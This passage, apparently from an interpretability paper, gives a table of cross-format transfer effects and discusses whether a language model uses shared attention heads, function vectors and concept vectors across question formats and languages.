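| Multiple choice | English, open | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French, open | 0.12 | 4 |
| English, open | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French, open | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

The results support the view that the model uses shared heads for open questions. For multiple-choice prompts, the effects are too small to show much, perhaps because the model also has to match its answer to a letter. Lasy and colleagues selected edges using Wikipedia and reused only that selection on other text collections. Opiełka and colleagues transferred the activations themselves, so their restorations could fail even if the model used the same heads in both formats.

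Concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation, and patching did not identify their heads as causes of the correct answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already present. They also say the concept heads might be a backup circuit. To test this, one could ablate the function-vector heads and check whether the concept heads become more important.
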